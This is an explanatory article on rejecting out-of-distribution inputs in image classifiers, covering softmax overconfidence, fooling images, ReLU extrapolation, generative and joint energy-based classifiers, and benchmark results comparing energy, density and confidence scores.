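# Rejecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs with Energy-Based and Generative Classifiers

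## Why do ordinary classifiers give confident answers to meaningless inputs?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from outside the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data. It matters especially for classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs also labels an aeroplane or a screenful of static "cat" or "dog", because it has no other outputs. In medical diagnosis or driving, an operator would rather have the system defer to a doctor or a second sensor than classify such an input.

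There are two broad ways to reject out-of-distribution inputs. One is to take an ordinary classifier, which models only p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, and look for warning signs in its outputs. The other is to use a classifier that also models the inputs themselves. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and uses Bayes' rule to get the label. An energy-based classifier assigns each input an energy, a number that is low where the model's density is high. Both are motivated by the way ordinary classifiers fail.

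### Logits, confidence and a threshold

A neural classifier first computes one raw number per class. These numbers, the logits, can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities. With K classes and logits f₁(x) to f_K(x), the probability of class k is

p(y = k | x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))].

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and an image produces the logits 5, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 148, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. The classifier labels the image "cat" with a confidence of 0.946, the largest of the three probabilities.

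The simplest rejection rule rejects an input when the classifier's confidence is at or below a threshold, as in *Igeood* (2022), a paper on OOD detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration, still describes it as the simplest and most widely used baseline.

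### Four kinds of input

Whether the rule works depends a good deal on what arrives, and the literature tends to run several different cases together.

*Natural images from another dataset* show things a person can name, such as the house numbers in photographs that a classifier of animals and vehicles might receive. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class absent from training, from covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the style is new, as when a cartoon cat replaces a photographed one. Under covariate shift, a correct label still exists, and a user may well prefer it to a rejection.

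*Noise and other nonsense* covers static, shuffled pixels and abstract patterns. A person would assign these to no class at all.

*Ambiguous blends* fit more than one class, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, or a photograph containing two labelled objects. A classifier should assign low confidence to these inputs, even though they may come from the training distribution. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) calls such an input a "known-unknown" and an input that belongs to none of the classes an "unknown-unknown".

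*Slightly perturbed real images*, usually called adversarial examples, look unchanged to a person, but the classifier mislabels them. A perturbed photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the ideal output is "cat", and rejection is second best.

### Measuring a rejection rule

Researchers mostly grade rejection rules by AUROC and FPR95. An invented example with 20 in-distribution images and four OOD images shows how each works. One in-distribution image has confidence 0.55, one has 0.70, and the other eighteen lie between 0.90 and 0.99. The OOD images have confidences 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.999.

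AUROC is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect rule. Here, 20 in-distribution images and 4 OOD images make 80 pairs. The OOD image at 0.50 scores below all 20 in-distribution images, the one at 0.60 below 19, the one at 0.80 below 18, and the one at 0.999 below none. The in-distribution image therefore scores higher in 57 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

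FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the rule accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Here the threshold must accept 19 of 20 in-distribution images, so it is just below 0.70. Two of the four OOD images score above it, so FPR95 is 50%. Both numbers are averages over the OOD images the tester happened to collect. The rule misranks a quarter of the pairs because of the image at 0.999, but no threshold can reject that image without also rejecting every in-distribution image.

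In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise to a small classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and its mean confidence was 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. The AUROC was still 0.90, because it depends on how inputs rank rather than on their absolute confidence, and real digits mostly scored higher than the noise. For typeface letters, the mean confidence was 92% and the AUROC was 0.85. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that a softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own but a fairly good basis for ranking.

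That ranking holds only when nobody is deliberately trying to disrupt it. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, then measured its confidence on other inputs.

| Input to the CIFAR-10 network | Mean confidence | AUROC | FPR95 |
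|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | – | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.850 | 78.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 71.5% |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.827 | 81.8% |
| The same kind of noise, altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.035 | 100% |
| Perturbed test images | 1.000 | 0.034 | 100% |

Despite an AUROC of about 0.85, the network accepts more than three quarters of the house numbers at a threshold that keeps 95% of real photographs, as the last column shows. Hein and colleagues also altered noise images by letting each pixel move by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whatever direction raised the network's confidence. The results still looked like noise, but the network was almost always more confident in them than in real photographs, so tests on random noise are a weak guide to how it handles noise chosen to raise its confidence.

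### Fooling images

In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images for two standard networks of the time: LeNet, trained on MNIST digits, and AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The algorithm stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step, it picks one of these images at random, mutates a copy, and runs the copy through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher.

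The images were encoded in two ways. The direct encoding started each pixel at a random value and mutated it independently of the others. The indirect encoding used a small auxiliary network to compute each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition.

On digits, both the direct and indirect encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like handwriting. Confidence was lower on ImageNet, where direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. Patterned images from the indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real validation photographs and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly, so any threshold low enough to accept most real photographs would also accept the typical patterned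 image. Gradient ascent, which follows the network's own derivatives towards higher confidence, also produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99%.

Many of the patterned images described as unrecognisable contain a fragment of the class in question, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. A viewer who learns the label can often see where it came from. Nguyen and colleagues infer that evolution had to produce only features that separate one class from the other 999, not a whole object. Some of these features also fool other networks. On average, about 6% of the images evolved against one ImageNet network received the same label at 99% confidence or more from a second network that differed only in its random starting weights. Even when the outputs of three different architectures were averaged, evolution still found images above 90% confidence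 for 231 classes.

Newer networks than AlexNet can also be fooled. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments and added ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. It also introduced a much simpler search, which starts from a black image, changes one colour channel of one random pixel, keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises, and repeats this 50,000 times. The median confidence across the 1,000 classes reached 98.0% on ResNet-50 and 99.6% on ViT-B/16, with changes to 1.25% and 3.62% of the pixels respectively. The mean for ResNet-50 was only 79.5%, which implies that confidence stayed much lower for a fair number of classes. The transformer was the easiest of the three networks to fool in most of the tests. Both teams also tried retraining on fooling images as an extra class, with mixed results.

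The experiment shows that early convolutional networks are not the only ones that give confident answers to meaningless inputs. However, none of these three networks is recent, and the experiment does not show how the largest current vision models would perform.

### Confidence far from the data

Searches like these show that particular networks give confident answers to some meaningless inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that, for one large family of networks, such inputs must exist in almost every direction in input space.

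The family consists of networks that use the ReLU activation, max(0, t), or similar piecewise linear units. A ReLU unit either outputs zero (inactive) or passes its input through unchanged (active). For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear map plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class.

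For any input x, the point αx moves outwards along a ray as α grows. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot re-enter it. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, every logit changes linearly with α, at a slope that depends on the class.

Take two classes, and suppose that from α = 1 onwards the logits along the ray are

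f₁ = 0.3α + 1 and f₂ = 0.1α + 3.

The softmax depends only on the difference, d = 0.2α − 2, and the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−d)). At α = 1, class 2 is ahead with a probability of 0.86, and the two classes tie at α = 10. The probability of class 1 then rises to 0.88 at α = 20, 0.998 at α = 40, and 0.99995 at α = 60. By α = 200, double-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The constants 1 and 3 determine the label when α is small, but the slopes determine it when α is large, and because they are unequal, the gap grows without limit. The calculation does not measure whether αx resembles any training image.

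The theorem makes this general. Suppose V has no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost every x and every ε > 0, there is some α > 0 at which the network gives one class a probability of at least 1 − ε on the input αx, and that probability tends to 1 as α goes to infinity. The only exceptions are directions in which the two steepest slopes tie, which form a set of measure zero. The condition on the rows is mild, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless its output is constant. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident probabilities, only means that α must be larger to reach the same confidence, because the slopes shrink but stay unequal.

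The theorem is less relevant to images than its title suggests. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the ray usually leaves the box of valid images long before α gets large. Hein and colleagues acknowledged this limit and tested whether high confidence persists inside the box. They scaled up uniform noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then projected the scaled noise back into the box. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the dataset, still received more than 95% confidence. This is an empirical result that the theorem does not entail. The theorem also cannot explain fooling images in ViT-B/16, which is not piecewise linear because it uses attention layers and smooth activations.

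The growth of the logits is a property of the architecture that other architectures lack. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of those points, every bump is nearly zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each class gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove this as well, and for any desired accuracy they give an explicit distance beyond which it holds. They left open how to get the same behaviour from a deep network.

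Inside the box, overlapping features may cause more of the overconfidence than runaway extrapolation does. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) summarises 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues, who gave more weight to this overlap. It occurs in the network's last layer, where a foreign input can land among the features of a familiar class. Li and colleagues show how such overlap arises. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. Training had not rewarded features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the two overlapped so heavily that a detector based on distance in feature space reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

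### No probability left for "none of these"

The softmax would cause a problem even in a network with well-behaved logits. Its outputs must sum to one over the known classes, so a classifier of cats, dogs and horses divides all the probability among those three, whatever the image shows. For an image of something else, the best it can do is spread the probability evenly, but that is also the correct output for an ambiguous blend of the three classes, so a confidence threshold cannot distinguish the two cases.

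Li and colleagues tested whether scores computed from a classifier's logits can distinguish ambiguous in-distribution images from OOD ones. They compared ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given several valid labels with images of classes absent from ImageNet, and the scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite error, accepting OOD images as in-distribution, was just as common. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet and several OOD collections, the average FPR95 of such scores was over 60%. They argue that no adjustment to the score will fix this, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits, while OOD detection needs to establish whether any of them does. For example, a cat–dog classifier may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane has a feature the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

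The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which might carry some evidence about whether the image resembles anything in the training data. Subtracting 10 from each logit in the earlier example changes 5, 2 and 0 to −5, −8 and −10, but "cat" still has a probability of 0.946 because the shift cancels out of the fraction.

Nguyen and colleagues had already attributed their fooling images to the way a model of p(y|x) divides the whole input space among its classes, which can give a class a far larger region than its real examples occupy. A model of the joint distribution p(x, y) would also yield p(x), and a user could discount a confident label wherever p(x) is low. They thought such models might be harder to fool, but they could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet.

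## How could a generative or energy-based classifier recognise a foreign input?

Two main kinds of classifier supply the input density p(x) that Nguyen and colleagues had in mind. A generative classifier starts from the density of each class. A joint energy-based model (JEM) starts from an ordinary classifier and derives a density from its logits. In both, density and confidence are separate numbers, so one can be high while the other is very low.

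### Classification by Bayes' rule

Suppose a model gives p(x|y), the density of inputs within class y, and p(y), the share of inputs that belong to that class. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

The denominator is the overall density of the input, added up over all K classes:

p(x) = p(x|1) p(1) + … + p(x|K) p(K).

The class shares are easy to estimate from the training set, but the class densities are much harder. Yin (2022) notes in *Generative Robust Classification* that the densities may contain a lot of structure that has little effect on the label. A classifier that only has to output labels can ignore this structure, but the structure may help detect OOD inputs.

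A one-dimensional example shows why the density needs its own check. Take two equally common classes, each a Gaussian with variance 1, centred at −1 and +1. Bayes' rule reduces to

p(+1 | x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2x)].

At x = 1, the centre of the right-hand class, the confidence is 0.88 and the density p(x) is 0.23. At x = 10, where neither class produces inputs in practice, the density is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, yet the confidence is 0.999999998. The posterior depends only on the ratio of the two class densities. At x = 10 these are about 10⁻¹⁸ for the right-hand class and 2 × 10⁻²⁷ for the left-hand class, a ratio of about 5 × 10⁸.

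The model in this example is exactly right, so a better density estimate would not lower the confidence. The log-odds grow in proportion to x, like the logit gap of a ReLU network along a ray. Modelling p(x) helps only if the system also uses it to reject inputs.

For images, p(x|y) is a joint density over thousands of pixel values, and several families of model can estimate it. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, which gives a lower bound on the log density. A normalising flow passes the image through invertible layers that turn it into simple noise, which gives the exact density. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and a classifier built on one picks the label that makes the denoising most accurate. A method that needs less computation fits Gaussians to an ordinary network's features and scores an input by its Mahalanobis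 distance, the distance from a class centre relative to the spread in each direction. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) traces this method to early work on OOD detection. It models features rather than pixels, so it misses anything the features leave out.

Some models give each class's density only up to an unknown constant, which makes it hard to compare classes. Yin used ten separate networks, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and learned a correction for each. The corrections were all below 0.07 in size and raised accuracy only from 88.12% to 88.15%, although Yin warns that they may matter more on other datasets. In a JEM, all classes share one constant, which cancels out when classes are compared.

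### Reading a density off the logits

An energy-based model turns a function E(x) into a density by setting p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. The constant Z is the integral of exp(−E) over all possible inputs, which makes the density integrate to one. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, observed that the logits of an ordinary classifier can define such a model. They take the joint energy of an input and a label to be minus the logit, E(x, k) = −fₖ(x), so that

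p(x, k) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Z.

Adding this up over the labels gives p(x), and therefore the energy of the input alone:

E(x) = −log [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))].

LogSumExp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, is close to the largest logit when that logit is much larger than the rest. Dividing p(x, k) by p(x) cancels the normalising constant Z and gives the ordinary softmax, so the labels and confidences stay the same. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) counts joint energy-based models (JEMs) as generative classifiers because they model inputs and labels jointly, even though the label comes from a softmax.

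The energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. An input with logits (10, 0) and another with logits (−90, −100) both have a gap of 10, so the softmax gives both a confidence of 0.99995. Their energies are about −10 and +90, which means that the first input's density under the model is e¹⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10⁴³) times the second's. An energy threshold can therefore reject the second input and accept the first, which a confidence threshold cannot do.

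Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, express the relation between the two quantities as

log (confidence) = E(x) + largest logit.

Softmax confidence is high whenever the energy and the largest logit nearly cancel, however high or low the energy is. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a CIFAR-10 photograph a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, and an image of a house number a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

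That network was an ordinary classifier, trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Liu and colleagues argue that its energy still tracks density, because cross-entropy lowers the energy of training images. The loss's effect on the logits gives this argument some support. For each training image, the loss raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p(y|x) and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. If the logits can move freely, these changes together lower the energy once the correct class has more than half the probability.

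But cross-entropy depends only on p(y|x). Adding the same function of x to every logit leaves the loss unchanged and can produce any energy, so the loss does not determine a density. An ordinary classifier's energy may still rank inputs usefully, as it does for that pair, but only as a by-product of how networks learn. JEM training adds a term that depends on the energy.

### Three scores for one input

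Grathwohl and colleagues test three scores for deciding whether to reject an input. Each is meant to be higher for in-distribution inputs.

The first score is the log density, log p(x). Using −E(x) instead gives the same ranking, because log Z is the same for every input. The second score is the classifier's confidence. Grathwohl and colleagues added a third, "approximate mass", which is minus the length of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the input. It is near zero where the density is flat and strongly negative where the density changes quickly.

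For the two Gaussians, all three have simple formulas:

| Input x | Confidence | Density score | Approximate mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.881 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.998 | −3.6 | −2.0 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | −42.1 | −9.0 |

Confidence is highest at x = 10, where the other two scores are lowest. The input x = 0 is an ambiguous blend with low confidence but ordinary density. A system with both confidence and density scores could accept x = 0, flag its label as uncertain, and reject x = 10.

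Density and confidence also disagree in trained networks. On images of uniform noise, the density score of Grathwohl and colleagues' JEM reached an AUROC of 1.0, but its confidence score reached only 0.41, so a noise image received higher confidence than an in-distribution image more often than not.

The argument for approximate mass is based on the fact that, in high dimensions, the densest point of a distribution can be quite unlike its samples. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR image, is densest at its centre, but so little volume lies near the centre that almost every sample is about 55 units away. A density score would rate the centre above all of these samples. Grathwohl and colleagues expect the density to change quickly around such an untypical point, which would give it a large gradient and a low approximate mass.

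That expectation fails for the Gaussian itself. The length of its log-density gradient equals the distance from the centre, so it is zero at the centre and about 55 at a typical sample. Approximate mass is therefore also highest at the centre. It can detect a sharp, isolated peak but not a smooth one, so it is best treated as a heuristic.

### Training a joint energy-based model

JEM training maximises the joint likelihood of images and labels, which splits into two parts:

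log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

Maximising log p(y|x) is ordinary cross-entropy training. Maximising log p(x) is harder because log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, and nobody can compute Z for a space of images. Its derivative, however, is an average over inputs drawn from the model. For network weights θ,

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = average of ∂E(x′)/∂θ over model samples x′ − ∂E(x)/∂θ.

Following this gradient lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of samples from the model. Both changes are needed because lowering the energy of every input by the same amount would increase Z to match and leave the density unchanged.

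The samples come from Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image downhill in energy and adds a little noise. To save time, the chains usually continue from earlier samples, which the program keeps in a replay buffer. Grathwohl and colleagues took this arrangement from *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019), by Du and Mordatch. With pixel values between −1 and 1, each training update works as follows:

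1. Draw a batch of labelled training images and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Draw an equal number of starting images. Each comes from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples with probability 95%, and otherwise is fresh uniform noise.
3. Apply 20 Langevin steps to each starting image. A step subtracts the gradient of the energy with respect to the pixels and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.
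4. Change the weights to reduce the cross-entropy plus E(x) − E(x̂), where x is a real image and x̂ is a finished sample.
5. Put the finished samples back in the buffer.

Step 4 of Grathwohl and colleagues' pseudocode has the opposite sign, so minimising it as written would raise the energy of real images.

Twenty steps are too few for accurate sampling, so the estimate of the density gradient is biased. Splitting the likelihood into p(y|x) and p(x) keeps that bias out of the classification term. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained p(x|y) instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 30.1%. The density term itself lowers accuracy only slightly, since the same network trained as an ordinary classifier gets 93.6% without batch normalisation, a standard component that the JEMs also omit, and 95.8% with it. The larger drawback is training time, because each Langevin step takes about as much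 computation as one step of ordinary training.

The sampler also departs from the theory of Langevin dynamics, which ties the amount of noise to the step size. For JEM's step size, the noise should have a standard deviation of about 1.4, 140 times the value JEM uses. With so little noise, sampling is close to plain gradient descent on the energy. Yang and Ji's *JEM++* therefore describes training as a game in which the sampler looks for low-energy images and the weight update raises their energy.

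The sampler searches for low energy rather than high confidence, and the density term contains no explicit penalty for confidence, though it may still reduce confidence indirectly. Raising a sample's energy pushes each class's logit down in proportion to that class's probability, so the largest logit falls fastest if the logits can move independently. Logits of (10, 0) might become (5, 0), which lowers the confidence from 0.99995 to 0.993. But a network could also lower both logits by 5, to (5, −5), which raises the energy by almost the same amount and leaves the confidence unchanged.

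### Why training diverges

Training goes smoothly while real images and samples have similar energies, but Grathwohl and colleagues report that their models regularly diverged. Occasionally the buffer supplied an image with unusually high energy, above even that of fresh noise. Its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than those of the other images, and the resulting update ruined the network. They tried clipping the gradients, clipping the energies and skipping unusual images, but none of these stabilised training without hurting performance. Instead, they lowered the learning rate, restarted from saved checkpoints with a new random seed, or raised the number of Langevin steps from 20 to 40.

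Yang and Ji found that the official code regularly diverged before epoch 60 of a planned 150. They limited how far each Langevin step could move an image, and they restarted chains from samples of Gaussians fitted to the pixels of each class instead of from noise. These samples resemble blurred class averages, so the chains start closer to realistic images. Training became much more stable and did not diverge with the largest number of sampling steps they tried.

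The original recipe remains unreliable even with more computation. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, trained four JEMs on CIFAR-10 with 40 sampling steps per update from the start, two with the usual sampler and two with a variant. All four reached more than 92% accuracy, then collapsed between epochs 115 and 132. In the two runs where the collapse was logged, the average energy of the samples jumped from about −0.3 to 37 or 38, while the energy of real images changed by only about one. This fits the explanation that a bad image in the buffer causes the collapse, although Knopov did not keep the batch records needed to confirm it. Well before the collapse, the energy's ranking of photographs against house numbers depended on the random seed.

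Most later methods change the sampler. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes some that keep the sampling loop but reduce its computation and make it more stable, and others that replace it with a trained generator. Knopov also mentions methods that use a bounded deterministic search or combine an energy-based model with diffusion, and considers such structural changes more promising than another small adjustment to the sampler. Nearly all of this work is on images, so there is little evidence about JEMs for other kinds of data.

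### Which inputs the training reaches

The density term directly lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of the images where the Langevin chains end. The energy of any other input depends on how the network generalises.

Chains usually run for more than 20 steps because most of them continue from the buffer. With a 5% chance of a restart at each draw, an average chain gets 20 rounds of 20 steps, or 400 steps. The restarts matter for OOD detection because new chains keep moving from static towards realistic images. If a region of low energy lies downhill from static, a chain is likely to reach it, and the next update raises the energy there.

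Even 400 steps do not produce a fair sample of the model's density. In Grathwohl and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, samples almost always looked like frogs in young chains and like cars in old ones. In a correct sampler, the mix of classes would not depend on the age of the chain. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) describes a related problem, in which chains from different starting points tend to get stuck in different low-energy regions. A chain that has settled in one region therefore gives training little information about the others.

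Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, studied how short chains affect the learned energy. When the chains start from static and the sampler adds little noise, training adjusts the network's gradients so that the chains travel just far enough to reach realistic images in the steps available. The paths are nearly straight, and doubling the number of steps roughly halves the length of each step. Training then shapes the energy along these paths without making it a valid density.

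Nijkamp and colleagues ran the samplers of earlier models for much longer than in training. In every case, the realistic images turned into oversaturated, unnatural ones with much lower energy than real photographs. A density score would therefore rank those images above the training data. They conclude that such a model does not even approximate the density of its training set. They obtained realistic long-run samples from their own models, but this required carefully tuned noise and either 500 steps per update with a buffer or about 20,000 steps starting from static. They did not test JEM, which came later, but its 20 steps and very low noise are much closer to the settings of the models that failed than to those of the models that worked.

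The starting points also limit the search. Chains start from uniform noise, which always looks like grey static to a viewer. None starts from a house number, a smooth pattern or a blank image, so training corrects a low energy there only if a chain happens to pass nearby. Grathwohl and colleagues' results are consistent with this: the density score that separated static perfectly had an AUROC of only 0.51 on blank images. Yang and Ji's more stable recipe may narrow the coverage further, because its chains no longer start from static.

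A search for nonsense inputs that the classifier labels confidently follows the gradient of p(y|x) rather than that of p(x), so it can start from the same random noise as a Langevin chain and end at images that the chains never produced. When Grathwohl and colleagues ran such a search against their JEM, they got images with visible car features rather than noise, but a handful of examples cannot rule out other nonsense inputs that the model would label confidently.

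## How well do energy and density scores separate one image collection from another?

The most common test of a rejection score uses test images from the model's own dataset and images from an unrelated collection, with no attacker involved. A JEM's density score beats guessing on most of these tests, but a plain classifier's confidence often does better.

### JEM's three scores

Grathwohl and colleagues ran this test with models trained on CIFAR-10. They compared their JEM with Glow, a normalising flow, and IGEBM, Du and Mordatch's 2019 energy-based model. The baseline was a Wide-ResNet trained only to classify. The JEM is built on the same type of convolutional network. The values are AUROCs.

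| Score | Model | House numbers (SVHN) | Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Glow | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Density | IGEBM | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Density | JEM | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Confidence | Wide-ResNet | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Confidence | JEM | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Approximate mass | Glow | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
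| Approximate mass | IGEBM | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Approximate mass | JEM | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

JEM's density score wrongly ranks an image of a house number above a CIFAR-10 photograph in a third of pairs. Glow does so in 95% of pairs, apparently because its density depends on low-level properties such as smoothness. The Wide-ResNet does better than both, ranking 93% of pairs correctly without modeling the inputs. Density is also the weakest of JEM's three scores in every column.

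Approximate mass, the score based on the length of the density's gradient, is the most consistent score for JEM, at 0.78 to 0.83. It is less consistent on other models. On IGEBM it does better than density for house numbers but not for faces, and on Glow it gives 0.95 for house numbers and 0.29 for faces.

JEM clearly beats the plain network only on faces, where its three scores all fall between 0.75 and 0.79 and the plain network gets 0.62. Elsewhere the plain network's confidence reaches 0.97 on uniform noise and 0.99 on blank images, which leaves JEM little room for improvement.

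Density may separate image collections poorly partly because it varies so much among familiar images. Grathwohl and colleagues sorted images generated by their JEM and found that the 100 with the highest density were all cars. Within each class, the highest-density images showed a centred object on a white background, while the lowest-density images had colourful backgrounds such as forest. A density threshold would probably reject some images of ordinary animals in busy scenes before it rejected an unfamiliar object on a plain background.

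The 0.67 figure has also proved hard to reproduce. Knopov trained two JEMs that differed only in their random seed and measured the density score against house numbers at seven points in each run. The AUROC fluctuated between 0.42 and 0.57 in one run and rose from about 0.35 to 0.61 in the other. Both runs began below 0.5, which means the score ranked house numbers above photographs more often than not. Classification accuracy stayed above 92% in both runs from epoch 65 onwards, so it did not reflect these swings. There were only two runs, and both collapsed before the planned 150 epochs, so a complete run might still reach 0.67.

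Knopov also tried moving each test image through 20 Langevin steps before scoring it. This lowered the AUROC on all five OOD collections at both checkpoints tested. At the better checkpoint, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The steps pull every image towards low energy, which probably removes some of the difference that detection depends on.

### The energy of an ordinary classifier

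Liu and colleagues dropped the density training and computed the energy of a classifier that someone had already trained in the usual way. Their score is

−E(x) = T log [exp(f₁(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T)],

which for T = 1 is the LogSumExp that JEM uses. A large T makes the score depend on the average logit instead of the largest one, and Liu and colleagues found that detection got worse as they raised T to 1,000. They therefore leave T at 1, so only the threshold needs setting.

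For a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 across six OOD collections was 51.04% with confidence and 33.01% with energy. The average AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six collections. On house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48% to 36% while AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.910, so energy is the better score there when the threshold keeps 95% of CIFAR-10 images, but the worse one at some other thresholds.

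The gain was also smaller on a harder task. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, so the detector still accepted almost three quarters of the out-of-distribution images.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to widen the gap in energy. This requires a second, unlabelled training set of outliers, for which they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection scraped from the web, after removing the images it shares with CIFAR. The new loss is the usual cross-entropy plus 0.1 times

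average of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²,

where x_in is a training photograph and x_out an outlier. For CIFAR-10 the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. (The main text of the paper gives the candidate values for the two margins the wrong way round.)

The photograph from the earlier example has an energy of −11.19, which is 11.81 above its margin of −23, so its penalty is 139.5. An outlier with the house number's energy of −7.11 would be 2.11 below its margin, and its penalty would be only 4.5. Training therefore mainly lowers the photograph's energy until it falls below −23, where the penalty disappears.

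Energy-based fine-tuning with outliers took about six minutes on one GPU for ten passes over the data. It cut average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.32%, with no loss of accuracy. Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to spread probability evenly across classes for outliers, reached 8.53% with the same outliers. On CIFAR-100, energy-based fine-tuning reached 47.55% and Outlier Exposure reached 58.10%. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once. The outliers also came from a very broad collection of web images, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the method detects inputs unlike any of those images.

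### Does the energy score track density?

Liu and colleagues describe their score as provably aligned with the density of the inputs, but their proof covers only the density defined by the network's own energy. Cross-entropy training does not fit that density to the training data. The energy might still follow the data density in practice, but most of the experimental evidence is against this.

Published results suggest that training a classifier's energy to represent a density makes it worse at separating image collections, though this training should help if the score works by approximating a density. On house numbers, the energy of Liu and colleagues' ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for Grathwohl and colleagues' JEM and 0.57 and 0.61 for Knopov's two runs at comparable checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.87 for the ordinary classifier, 0.67 for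 the original JEM, and 0.64 and 0.62 for the new runs. The ordinary classifier also did better on textures and two collections of scenes. JEM's advantage on faces disappears too, because the ordinary classifier's energy scores 0.78 there.

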